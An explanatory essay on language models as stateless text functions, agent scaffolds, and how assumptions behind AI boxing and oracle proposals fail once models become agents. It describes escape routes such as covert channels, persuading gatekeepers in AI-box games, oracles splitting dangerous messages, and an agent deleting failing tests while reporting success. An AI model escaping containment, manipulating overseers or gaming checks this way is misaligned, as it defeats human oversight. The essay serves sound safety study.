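# Language models as stateless text functions, and the safety assumptions that failed once they became agents

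## The model as a function, and the loop that makes it an agent

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text likely to follow it. A language model agent combines a model with ordinary software that repeatedly calls it, carries out the actions specified in its output, and passes the results back to the model. The first popular chatbots were little more than a model with a text box, whereas agents edit files, run programs, search the web and send email.

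Long before language models worked well, some AI safety researchers argued that a powerful AI might be safe to use if its operators cut it off from the outside world ("boxing"), only let it answer questions (an "oracle"), or returned it to the same starting state after every use (a "reset"). A language model on its own comes close to meeting these conditions, but an agent made by adding software around the same model may not, even though the model's weights are unchanged.

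### A function from text to text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) separates two meanings of "language model". One is the assistant or agent that people converse with. The other, much narrower technical meaning is a system that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next word. In the book's example, given the phrase "so long and thanks for", the network assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and a word like "wasn't" a probability near zero. To generate text, a program picks a word at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the phrase and runs the network again on the longer text. With "all" added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. The program repeats this until the reply is complete.

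Strictly speaking, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words (the German *Trägheit*, "inertia", takes three). The network's output depends on its parameters, usually called weights, which are numbers set during training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. The model uses its weights to answer a question but doesn't change them.

Write w for the weights and x for the context, meaning all the text the model receives in a single call. The model is then a probability distribution over the next token, p_w(· | x). Repeated sampling extends this to whole replies. For a reply y made up of tokens y_1 to y_n,

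p_w(y | x) = p_w(y_1 | x) × p_w(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p_w(y_n | x, y_1, …, y_(n−1))

The right-hand side contains the weights, the context and the reply's own earlier tokens. It has no term for the date, the user or any previous conversation, so these can influence the reply only if someone writes them into x. A model in this sense is a stateless text function, meaning a fixed mapping from input text to a distribution over output text, with nothing kept between calls. In *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues write this function as f(p) → a, where p is the prompt and a is the answer, and add that there are no global variables that could store a history.

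Although the model is described as "fixed", the same question often gets different answers, mostly because of the random draw. An operator can remove the draw by always taking the most probable token, but hosted models still vary a little. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering article from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this to servers handling many users' requests in one batch. The size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order gives slightly different results. Other people's traffic can therefore change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen. The content of their requests has no effect, so this variation is noise and the function still has no memory.

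### Why a chat seems to remember

A chatbot seems to remember what a user typed a minute ago because the program around the model resends the conversation with each new message. Educated Guesswork's programming tutorial *Let's build a tool-using agent* demonstrates this with a small experiment. The first version of its chatbot sent the model only the newly typed line. When told "My shirt is blue" and then asked what colour the shirt was, it replied that it had no way to see or know. The second version used the same model but kept a list of everything both sides had written and sent the whole list every time, and it answered that the shirt was blue.

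Commercial services work in much the same way. The API for Anthropic's Claude models is stateless, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, and the caller sends the full conversation with every request. A developer can therefore make up earlier replies from Claude, and the model has no record of its own to check them against. *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) distinguishes the function the user sees, which takes a message and returns a reply, from the function that actually runs, which takes a message and a history and returns a reply and a longer history. The client software feeds that longer history back in with the next message, without showing it to anyone.

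Some providers now offer to store the history. OpenAI lets developers keep a conversation on its servers and refer to it by an identifier. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list a similar feature, in beta since November 2, whose stored conversations disappear within an hour of their last use. The stored text is still part of x, and OpenAI still charges for every earlier token as input.

When a conversation grows too long for the model's context, software outside the model usually replaces the older part with a summary, a step engineers call compaction. Waites set up a system to compact after a single message and then asked the model whether it had experienced compaction. The model answered no. It accurately described the summary in its context but mistook it for a briefing supplied at the start of the conversation. When Waites added a line to the context giving the number of compactions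 so far, the answers became correct. This is a reason not to read too much into a chatbot's statements about its own past, since they can be no more accurate than the text the surrounding software supplies.

### The loop

A developer turns a chatbot into an agent by adding tools. A tool is a function that the surrounding software can run, such as "read this file" or "send this message". The software describes the available tools in the context, and the model's output may then include a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs. A tool call does nothing by itself; the ordinary code around the model determines what, if anything, happens in the world. The Educated Guesswork tutorial, for example, includes a thermometer tool that always returns 25 without measuring anything, and the chatbot reported that the temperature was 25°C.

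That code is commonly called a scaffold or a harness. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) explain in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that some writers reserve "scaffold" for what developers assemble before the model runs and "harness" for the software that runs it. They add that the two blur in practice because the software keeps rebuilding the context as it goes. Either word can refer to the whole layer.

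One execution of an agent on one task, from first call to last, is a run, and it goes like this. At step t the scaffold holds a state s_t, which at the start is little more than the user's request and some standing instructions. The scaffold builds a context from that state, x_t = C(s_t), and calls the model, which returns an output a_t, a sample from p_w(· | x_t) just as before. If a_t contains a tool call, the scaffold executes it, and the environment (a file system, a website, another program) returns an observation o_t. The scaffold then computes its next state,

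s_(t+1) = U(s_t, a_t, o_t)

and goes round again. When an output arrives with no tool call in it, the loop ends and the user sees that text.

The simplest update rule U appends the new output and observation to the record. OpenAI's coding agent Codex mostly does this. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and how Codex resends everything to keep each request "fully stateless". The run as a whole still has state, because the record carries earlier outputs and observations into later calls.

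U doesn't have to be a plain append. Compaction, for example, is a U that discards information. O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, defines an agent in nearly the terms above, as a set of states, a function from states to prompts, and a function from a state and a model output to the next state. O'Connor then builds a system in which the model's output is the program that determines the next state, so the rule for what carries over from step to step comes from the model instead of being fixed in advance by a human. Six existing models, none of them trained for this, each solved at least 12 of 32 tasks from a benchmark of command-line work.

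The environment has a state too, and the formula for U leaves it out. In Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, a tool is a function that takes its inputs together with the current state of the environment, and returns an observation together with a new state of the environment. With e_t for the environment at step t,

(o_t, e_(t+1)) = Exec(a_t, e_t)

A run can therefore leave traces both in the scaffold's own records, s, and in the files, databases and mailboxes that make up e, and deleting s leaves e unchanged.

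The model therefore determines less of the system's behaviour than the everyday use of the word "AI" suggests. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists what the model does not determine: which observations are available, which actions the system permits, where long-term state is stored, and how the system checks its work and recovers from failures. These depend on C, U and Exec. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single question and answer as the degenerate case of an agent, with one call to the model and no external action. This view is useful because designers can add the missing pieces one at a time.

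### One request, handled twice

Suppose a developer wants help with a program that fails a test, a short piece of code that checks whether another piece behaves as it should.

In the single-answer version, the developer pastes the test and the relevant code into a chat and types "fix this failing test". The model returns an explanation and a corrected function but doesn't change the developer's file. A wrong or even malicious suggestion does no harm until somebody copies it into the program.

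Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes the other version, using almost the same request. The user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" (a source file), and the agent takes four steps.

1. The model's output asks for the command `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. The scaffold runs it and gets back three failures.
2. The output asks to read auth.ts and the file containing its tests. The scaffold returns the contents of both.
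3. The output asks for an edit to auth.ts and for another run of the tests. The scaffold makes the edit, and all three tests pass.
4. The output is a sentence reporting that the bug is fixed. It contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

The weights are the same at all four steps, but the context grows. The second call includes the failures, the third adds the two files, and the last adds the edit and the passing tests. The two versions have rather different lasting effects.

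| | Single answer | Four-step run |
|---|---|---|
| Text for the user | A suggested correction | A short report that the correction is in place |
| The file auth.ts | Same as before | New contents on disk |
| The tests | Nobody has run them | The scaffold has run them twice, along with any side effects they have |
| Record | The chat | A session log of files read and actions taken, which a later run can resume |

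Tests are programs, so running them can have side effects. They may write temporary files, fill a database or contact another server, and the agent's scaffold starts them without anyone looking at what they do.

A setting determines whether a person saw the edit before it happened. Claude Code can ask for approval, accept file edits automatically, or skip approvals altogether, and Anthropic advises developers to use the last mode only in isolated environments. Another setting limits the number of steps, and a limit of two would have stopped this run before the edit. These controls are all part of the scaffold, so studying the model's weights would not show which of them were on.

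Bolin similarly notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it changes, and that its closing message signals that the work is over. A user who reads only that message sees only the agent's report of its changes. The agent could have deleted the three failing checks and ended with the same cheerful message.

### Six assumptions

People used to thinking of a language model as a text function tend to believe certain things about any system that contains one. These beliefs are reasonable for a bare model answering questions in a chat window, and they are roughly what boxing and oracle proposals needed to be true.

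1. Nothing carries over between runs. Each call starts from the same weights and whatever text the caller supplies, so yesterday's conversation cannot affect today's.
2. Output does nothing until a person acts on it. A bad answer is a bad piece of text, and a human being stands between it and the world.
3. Input comes from the people the system serves. The context holds the developer's instructions and the user's messages, and no outsider gets to add to it.
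4. The system stays where its operators put it. A function that returns text has no way to reach another computer.
5. Runs are independent of one another. A thousand conversations going on at once are a thousand separate events, apart from the rounding noise.
6. Testing the model's answers tests the system. If answers are all the system produces, a large enough sample of them is a sample of everything it does.

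The first and fifth assumptions are easy to confuse. The first is about earlier runs, and it fails when an agent finds notes that one of them left for it. The fifth is about other agents running at the same time, and it can fail when two of them work in a shared folder, even if the operators wipe that folder every night.

A system can lose one of these properties and keep others. A chat service that stores conversations and loads them into later sessions has given up the first, but it may have no tools, in which case its output still has no effect until someone reads it. A program that summarises incoming email has given up the third, since anybody can send an email, but it need not remember anything or act on anything. A coding agent in a disposable copy of a project acts without a human reading its output first, but it can still start each run with nothing carried over from the last.

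Gertler and colleagues give a sharper example using two controls that people often group together as "security". Sandboxing limits what the agent's code can reach, and permissions determine which actions need approval. An agent in a sound sandbox may still destroy the files it was given to work on, which breaks the second assumption but not the fourth. A strict approval rule does nothing about a process that has already escaped its sandbox.

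The sixth is the least independent of the set, because if any of the others fails, the system will behave in ways that a sample of answers misses. But it can also fail by itself. On a benchmark of mobile software tasks that Gertler and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 12% of 50 tasks in the scaffold of Cursor, a commercial code editor, and 2% in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold. The comparison did not hold computing effort equal, so the ratio is only weak evidence of the scaffold's effect. Still, the same model got very different results, and a tester who had tried it only in OpenCode would have had a poor idea of how it performed in Cursor.

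Separability can vary between an agent's tools. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox covers only the tool that runs shell commands, and tools that users connect from elsewhere must enforce their own limits. A single agent can therefore satisfy the fourth assumption in one action and violate it in the next.

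## What boxing and oracle proposals assumed

The six assumptions are older than language models. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how someone could run an untrusted program on private data and be sure that it leaked nothing. Yampolskiy traces the idea of boxing an AI to this question in *The AI containment problem*. AI safety researchers later asked the same question about a superintelligent AI whose goals might conflict with those of its makers. One proposal was a question-answering AI called an oracle, a term that LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

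Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the oracle proposal at length in *Thinking inside the box* and concluded that an oracle might in general be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

### Three things the design needed

"Thinking Inside the Box" (2012) tries not to depend on any particular AI design, because nobody knew at the time what a superintelligent AI would look like inside. It does assume that the AI runs on hardware that takes up a limited space, that its operators can easily shut it down or reset it, and that its background knowledge sits in a separate read-only module they can detach.

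Each of these makes some control possible. Operators can't confine a program that is spread over thousands of computers on the internet. Resetting an AI requires a known earlier state to restore. The read-only module makes resets practical, because operators can wipe everything the AI worked out while answering a question without erasing its knowledge of chemistry. If its knowledge and its recent experience were mixed together in one memory, they would have to erase both or keep both.

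How easily an oracle can be shut down depends partly on whether people are willing to do it. In a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, the Oxford group warn that an oracle could become so important to the economy that people would not dare turn it off, whatever it did.

### The controls

The most literal control is a physical box. The group suggest a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), perhaps filled with inert gas, buried in a concrete bunker and surrounded by explosives that a human gatekeeper can set off. This protects the fourth assumption, that the system stays where its operators put it. The group are fairly confident about physical measures and prefer simple ones to sophisticated ones, because an AI could conceivably use a blinking light to hack an advanced lock but couldn't break down a wall without limbs. They admit that the box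 doesn't control the oracle's answers, which have to leave it for the oracle to be useful.

The oracle also gets no robot arms, and as little control as possible over anything with moving parts. An AI that could build things in a factory would have countless physical ways to escape, and the group count removing those as a definite achievement. The second assumption is that, without manipulators, the AI's output does nothing until a person acts on it. But people can build what the oracle designs, and the group worry that it could give its operators a brilliant technology with an undetectable "poison pill" inside.

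Throttling the output limits how much the AI can tell anyone. An oracle restricted to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" would need far longer to talk a person into something. This also supports the second assumption, because the human in the middle sees less that could deceive them. The group concede that every extra question gives the oracle another chance to pass on part of a secret message. If the oracle may state a probability to three significant figures, every extra digit gives it another chance too, although its operators would need fewer follow-up questions. An oracle that answers briefly can also still push human affairs in a direction it chooses through the content of its answers.

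Of the proposed controls, resets make an oracle most like a stateless function. In the version that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom credit to the philosopher Toby Ord, operators return the oracle to the same starting state after every answer. It then can't spend a year earning a reader's trust before asking for a favour, because it won't remember the plan. The first assumption is therefore that nothing carries over between runs. The companion paper rates resets as more useful than virtual worlds and input limits, but claims only that they prevent "certain types" of long-term plan.

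Some types of plan could survive a reset. Resetting the machine doesn't undo the effects of its earlier answers, so if Tuesday's answer leads a reader to ask a different question on Wednesday, or somebody pastes it into Wednesday's question, the input carries information from the day before. Copies that start from identical states may also reason identically, in which case each could work out its part in a plan without remembering anything.

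The group ranked virtual worlds, or "fake levels of reality", next after resets. The oracle runs on a virtual machine (software that imitates a whole computer) inside another virtual machine. An AI that broke out of the inner machine would still be inside the outer one, and its operators would have another chance to notice before it reached a real network. Virtual worlds are a second line of defence for the fourth assumption. The group thought them useful mainly when a highly technical AI gets highly technical questions, presumably because an AI that knows a lot about human affairs has more to check its surroundings against. This approach can also backfire if operators tell an AI that it is in a simulation when its network is real.

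The last control is to limit the AI's input so that it stays ignorant about the people outside. The authors doubt that this works, because a superintelligence could deduce a great deal from any question, and the operators could not know how much they had given away. Of these controls, this one comes closest to the third assumption, that input comes from the people the system serves, but it deals with what an AI might learn from its input rather than who wrote it. Only its operators type questions to an oracle in a bunker, so the authors had little reason to think about messages from strangers.

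The fifth and sixth assumptions appear among the group's "checks and balances", which are ways to catch an AI misbehaving. Operators could ask several different oracles the same question while preventing them from communicating. A lie would then succeed only if all the oracles happened to tell the same one, so the check depends on separate runs being independent.

Operators could also verify a random selection of answers, chosen after the oracle has given them so that it can't prepare. The group thinks that a thousand such checks would give a pretty good estimate of trustworthiness, however many questions people went on to ask. If all thousand answers are correct, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%. That still allows up to 3,000 bad answers in a million, and a single bad answer from a superintelligence might be enough to cause disaster. The method also covers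 only questions that people could have solved themselves, given time, and it assumes that only the answers need checking.

### The reader as the weak point

All these controls leave a person reading the AI's text, and the main objection at the time was that text is enough to persuade that person to let the AI out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, kept meeting people who thought they could safely talk to a boxed AI because they could always refuse to release it. In 2002 he challenged two of them to a game in which he played the AI and they played the gatekeeper. Each game was a private text chat lasting at least two hours. Yudkowsky offered to pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if the gatekeeper still refused to let him out, but both gatekeepers let him out.

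Yudkowsky's later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, which he played after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won one and lost two, bringing his record to three wins in five games. According to the Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Justin Corwin ran another 26 trials with no time limit and recruited his opponents himself, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him. Corwin also got out in many of his trials, but not all.

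The rules that Yudkowsky wrote down after the second game help the AI in some ways and hinder it in others. The gatekeeper has to keep talking and must decide alone, without consulting friends. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the game skips ahead a week. If the gatekeeper tests the AI's cure for cancer, the AI player decides how the test comes out. But only a voluntary release counts as a win. Tricking the gatekeeper doesn't count, and neither does obtaining an internet connection that can only request web pages, although Yudkowsky gives this as an example of something "a real AI could obviously use to get loose". Many agents now routinely have such a connection.

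Yudkowsky calls the results of this informal test "strictly anecdotal evidence". The players agree never to reveal what was said, so outsiders can't examine the winning arguments or check that both sides kept to the rules. His five opponents were volunteers, and even if they had been a random sample, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%.

But the people Yudkowsky was arguing with had claimed that nothing anyone could type would change their minds, and one counterexample is enough to refute that. The games are decent evidence against relying on one person's resolve, but much weaker evidence about an institution with sensible procedures. A reader discussing *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, about a later game that the AI player lost, remarked that a real gatekeeper could sleep on a proposal and consult other smart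 people, which the game forbids. A real superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky, though.

The Oxford group argue that even an imperfect box is worth having as a precaution, and that a safe oracle is much easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI. For example, libertarians and communists would want very different things from an AI that acts on its own, but they could agree that an oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately.

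LessWrong's entry gives the opposing argument that an oracle with goals of its own can have large effects through its answers. It would therefore be safe only if those goals were fully compatible with human ones, and anyone who could guarantee that could build a safe autonomous AI instead. Yudkowsky argued further that any good question-answerer will have such goals, because it has to pick out the few correct beliefs from a great many wrong ones. More computing power would help it do so, which gives it a reason to acquire more. The disagreement is over whether a system can answer questions well without caring about anything beyond the answer. Later proposals for "tool AI" and for collections of narrow AI services assumed that it could.

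### Containment as an engineering problem

*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) took up a problem posed by the philosopher David Chalmers, who imagined developing AI inside a virtual world from which nothing could leak out. Chalmers saw that this was either impossible or pointless, since people have to observe an AI to get any use from it. He also required that no information about humans leak in, which a plain box does not ensure. An AI that had read enough human writing could work out how to behave so that its observers would want to release it, even without talking to them. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so its training already violates this requirement.

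Yampolskiy's own contribution was to bring in the computer security research that began with Lampson. Lampson distinguished legitimate channels, such as a text terminal, from covert ones that the designers never meant to carry information. In Yampolskiy's example of a covert channel, an AI sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. Lampson also required confinement to be transitive, meaning that if a confined program calls another program that its owner doesn't trust, the second program must be confined too. Agents that call tools often break this rule, as Codex does when it calls connected tools outside its sandbox.

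Yampolskiy proposed narrowing the legitimate channel by asking only "safe questions", which people could have answered without the AI given enough time. Suppose a scientist has two equally promising cancer treatments, each needing three years to develop and test. The AI gives a one-bit answer saying which to try first. A wrong answer wastes three years, which the scientist might have lost anyway by guessing. But few interesting questions are like this, and operators who see the benefits will be tempted to relax the restriction a little at a time.

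Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, came closest to describing a stateless text function. They wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a human's, and thought its operation should be interpretable as "a series of pure, deterministic function calls". The result of a pure function depends only on its inputs, and running the function changes nothing else. Each of their requirements for a container prevents some departure from this.

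Several of their requirements closely match the six assumptions. The container must block unintended channels (the fourth assumption), including the internet, radio interference and deleted files that are still readable on a disk. Operators must be able to restore the hardware to a pristine condition after each test (the first), so the AI must never be able to rewrite firmware, the software built into hardware devices. Experiments that run at the same time or on the same machines must not be able to signal to each other (the fifth).

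Their more distinctive requirement is that the AI should have no direct control over log files or debugging information, so that a programmer who inspects its state sees the computation that really took place. The same inputs should also produce the same behaviour again, with any randomness coming from a known seed. Otherwise the testers can't trust their own observations, and the sixth assumption can fail even in a perfectly sealed box with no network connection.

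Babcock and colleagues knew of no software that met all their requirements, and they worried about the drawbacks of strict containment. Restricting an AI to a few multiple-choice questions would keep it from persuading people to release it, but would severely reduce its usefulness and make it harder to study. They thought AI research in 2016 needed only light measures, no more trouble than using a software library, and that anything heavier was unlikely to be adopted. A sequel, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), offered guidelines for building containers that resist information leaks, social engineering and cyberattacks from within.

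### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two oracle designs meant to be safe even in the worst case of manipulation. It assumes a perfect box, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle, and at least one possible answer that would lead its readers to release the oracle. Release brings the highest possible reward, so an oracle that maximises reward will give such an answer.

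A counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only for answers that nobody reads. Each time it answers, there is a small chance of an "erasure", in which case nobody reads the answer.

- If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
- If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system records it, waits until the true outcome is known, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

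Suppose the question asks for a number F, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle answers o. Let I be 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a way of marking predictions that gives the best expected mark to a predictor who reports the true expected value. Minus the squared error, −(F − o)², is a common one. Writing E for the erasure and 𝔼 for an expected value, the oracle's expected reward is

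𝔼[R] = −P(E) × 𝔼[(F − o)² | E]

The escape answer e no longer gives the oracle any advantage, because the reward is zero whenever someone reads it, whatever happens next. P(E) is a positive constant, so it doesn't affect which answer is best. The expected squared error equals the variance of F given an erasure plus (𝔼[F | E] − o)². Nobody reads o in an erasure, so o can't influence F there and affects only the last term. The oracle therefore does best by answering o = 𝔼[F | E], its honest expectation of what will happen if nobody ever reads its answer.

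A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its prediction, which isn't always what its readers want to know. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, using only erased episodes, in which nobody saw the prediction. Its error fell to zero in those episodes but not in the others, where the prediction influenced investors and the profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have made 6, the network learns to predict 6, and publishing this prediction raises the actual profit to 7.8. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on published predictions would do best to predict 10.5, because publishing that figure makes it correct (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). The counterfactual oracle is less accurate here because it doesn't choose predictions for their effect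 on profits.

The design has demanding conditions. The oracle must have no way to influence the automatic checker. The question must be precise enough for a machine to mark the answer, and the facts needed to mark it must become available. To ask whether a medical treatment works, for example, the operators must be willing to test it whenever an erasure happens. They must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first could anticipate this and predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. Feedback is also slow. If one answer in every hundred is erased, an oracle that needs 1,000 marked answers to learn must answer about 100,000 questions.

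Above all, the episodes must be separate, meaning that the oracle's objective includes only the reward from the current episode. If the objective were total reward over a year, the oracle would again have an incentive to manipulate readers. An answer that people read on Monday would still earn nothing that day, but it might persuade them to ask very easy questions from then on, which would raise the reward in later episodes where the answer is erased. Wiping the oracle's memory each night would not be enough to remove this incentive, because an oracle without a memory can still act for the sake of later rewards.

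In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) later rebuilt the counterfactual oracle within a broader method. An AI using this method works out the best action in a deliberately altered model of the world, then performs that action in the real world.

### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts the oracle's answers to exclude dangerous ones. Its operators list answers that they are confident cannot lead to the oracle's release, and the oracle picks one. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, the operators might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

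People read these answers, so the choice of question matters. If the oracle names the company whose shares will rise most next week, investors may buy them and make the prediction true. The worst questions are those where announcing an unlikely answer makes it likely, because the oracle is then deciding the outcome. The best questions have the same right answer whether or not anyone hears it. Some questions require the operators to set up a comparison. For example, to find out which of several research projects is most promising, they could fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did.

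This design also needs separate episodes, because a series of harmless answers might add up to a harmful message. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of operators who are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but whose question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. The operators might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half is one of 32 safe messages, but the operators will read one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, and some of those could be unsafe. If neither half can earn its reward until both are in, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message and share the benefit. The remedy is to check and reward the first half and shut that oracle down before asking the second, which works only if someone can verify half an answer by itself.

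### How much an answer can carry

A message chosen from N possibilities carries at most log₂ N bits. A choice among three answers carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Each token from a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, slightly more than ten three-way answers. A reply of 1,000 tokens carries at most about 16,600 bits, and an agent that produces 500 such outputs in one run can send at most about 8.3 million bits.

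| Output | Possible messages | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes", "no" or "undetermined" | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| A probability to three decimal places | about 1,000 | about 10 bits |
| One reply of 1,000 tokens | 10^5,000 | about 16,600 bits |
| A run of 500 such outputs | 10^2,500,000 | about 8.3 million bits |

The second column shows why the low-bandwidth argument doesn't extend to ordinary chatbots. A person can think through what would happen after each of three answers, but not after each of 10^5,000.

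The last column gives upper bounds. Real text carries much less information because most of it is predictable. The model gave "the" a probability of 0.77 after "so long and thanks for all", so the word conveys about 0.4 bits there, out of a possible 16.6 or so.

The number of bits in a message also doesn't measure how dangerous it is. A megabyte of rainfall records (about 8 million bits) is harmless, while one bit can reveal whether someone has a particular disease. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) makes this point about AI systems that might leak secrets to each other. Capacity multiplied by the number of messages limits how much they can leak, but even a small leak can do great harm because a strategic sender will use whatever capacity it has to send the most damaging fact. A limit on capacity is therefore most useful when it is tight enough to rule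 out even the smallest dangerous message, as a short list is meant to do.

The harm also depends on what receives the output. A command that deletes a folder takes only a few tokens, well under 200 bits. A scaffold that runs shell commands would delete the folder on receiving it, while a person would just see a line of text. In the 500-step run, most of the output goes to software. The run comes to about 375,000 words, at roughly three-quarters of a word per token, and would take a person 25 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

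## Why language models seemed to fit the oracle design

Karnofsky (2012), who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought ordinary software already answered questions well without pursuing any goal beyond the answer. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes much better than he can, displays the best one and leaves the driving to him. The program has no goal of getting him to follow the route, so deceiving him would serve no purpose. He called an AI that works this way a "tool" and argued that even a very advanced AI could be one. For a short time around the end of 2022, chatbots looked much like what he had described.

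### Showing an action or carrying it out

Karnofsky described tools and agents as two-step programs that both begin by calculating the action A that would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool shows the user A, its probable consequences and some other actions that scored well. Programmers can choose which second step to write if they can separate it from the calculation, which Karnofsky believed was possible in most or all modern software.

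Karnofsky read the oracle literature as describing either a hostile AI kept under guard or an AI carefully designed to want to answer questions. A tool in this sense wouldn't need to be confined, because it wouldn't want anything.

One objection was that an AI has to collect data to score its options, and collecting data is a way of acting. Karnofsky replied that a tool would treat its data, D, as fixed and could recommend collecting more. The tool might also have a few simple, safe ways of fetching data, such as calling one of Google's services, and developers could stop reviewing particular kinds of request once the review had proved unnecessary. Developers later turned chatbots into agents in a similar way, gradually adding tools and removing approval steps.

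In the comments on Karnofsky's post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky accepted that tools might be somewhat safer than agents but denied that they would be much easier to design. He argued that a mistake in the mathematics of a powerful AI would do similar damage whether its makers called it a tool or an agent. Another commenter worried that people could hand over control of the world by carrying out a long plan that they didn't understand and couldn't check. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a good plan makes full use of the available resources, and the AI itself is one of the user's best resources. The best plan a tool can find may therefore be to run the tool as an agent, and a tool that accurately reported its best plan would then recommend this.

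A systems administrator in the same discussion described a more ordinary route from answering questions to acting, office automation. He routinely writes a program to answer some question and, once it answers reliably, lets it act with as little human input as possible, often as an unattended background process. He added that even with long experience, "I still get surprises".

### Why people would automate the second step

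Karnofsky had also heard the argument that people would build agents to outrace their rivals. He thought anyone that reckless would ignore safety research too, so the remedy was to stop people from launching unsafe agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, Gwern argued that ordinary commercial pressure would lead people to build agents even if they weren't reckless.

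Part of the argument is about speed. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a task takes, and the AI's share of the work gets k times faster, the whole task gets

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

times faster, which can never exceed 1/h. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, so no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast.

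Requiring a person's approval also slows the work by a larger factor as the AI gets faster. Suppose a coding model takes 10 seconds for each step and a developer takes 50 seconds to approve it. Removing the developer makes the work six times faster. If a later model takes only one second, each step still takes 51 seconds with approval, so removing the developer makes the work 51 times faster.

The person may not catch errors either. Gwern cites "advanced chess", in which people play with computer assistance. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions, and from around 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

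The essay's other argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, even at answering questions. A system that can choose which data to look at, how long to compute, when to consult a database and which experiment to run next will learn more than one that must accept the data it is given. Gwern points out that an agent can always behave like a tool by declining to act, so a well-trained agent should do at least as well. This argument is about performance and doesn't show that the agent would be as safe.

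Gwern's prediction about intelligence has a mixed record. His example was AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go that first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself. But language models got most of their knowledge from predicting a fixed collection of text, without taking actions, and became very useful that way. Developers then moved closer to what Gwern expected by using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outcomes, to train models to reason at length and use tools.

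The economic prediction has held up better. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies make their systems more agentic because customers want it and it makes business sense. It also makes the stronger claim that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, even if its developers wanted a docile tool. If so, leaving out the "execute" step would not be enough.

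### Problem-solvers that start afresh

Gwern's argument assumes that the useful system is a single agent that improves as it works. The engineer K. Eric Drexler spent several years developing an alternative in which no part of the system needs to persist. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) considers a difficult case in which AI can already design better AI, nobody understands how the resulting systems work internally, and companies will use them anyway.

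The proposal separates the ability to learn from what has been learned. Developers ask an AI to rewrite another AI to have the minimum description length (MDL), meaning it is as small as possible while still able to learn any subject. The rewriting tends to remove vocabulary, facts about the world and plans for changing it, because they take up space and aren't needed for learning. Developers then teach each copy of the small AI one specialism and keep track of what they teach it. For example, a system that designs aircraft might know a lot about heat and airflow but nothing about politics.

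Tasks bring in information too, and a specialist might infer what the outside world is like from a long series of them. Drexler therefore has each specialist start from a saved checkpoint, with nothing carried forward from earlier tasks. This is the same reset the oracle designers proposed, applied routinely to working software. A looser version would let the specialist keep finished products such as theorems or circuit designs. Drexler also warned that people could combine safe components into a risky system, which would still be true if every component retained nothing between tasks.

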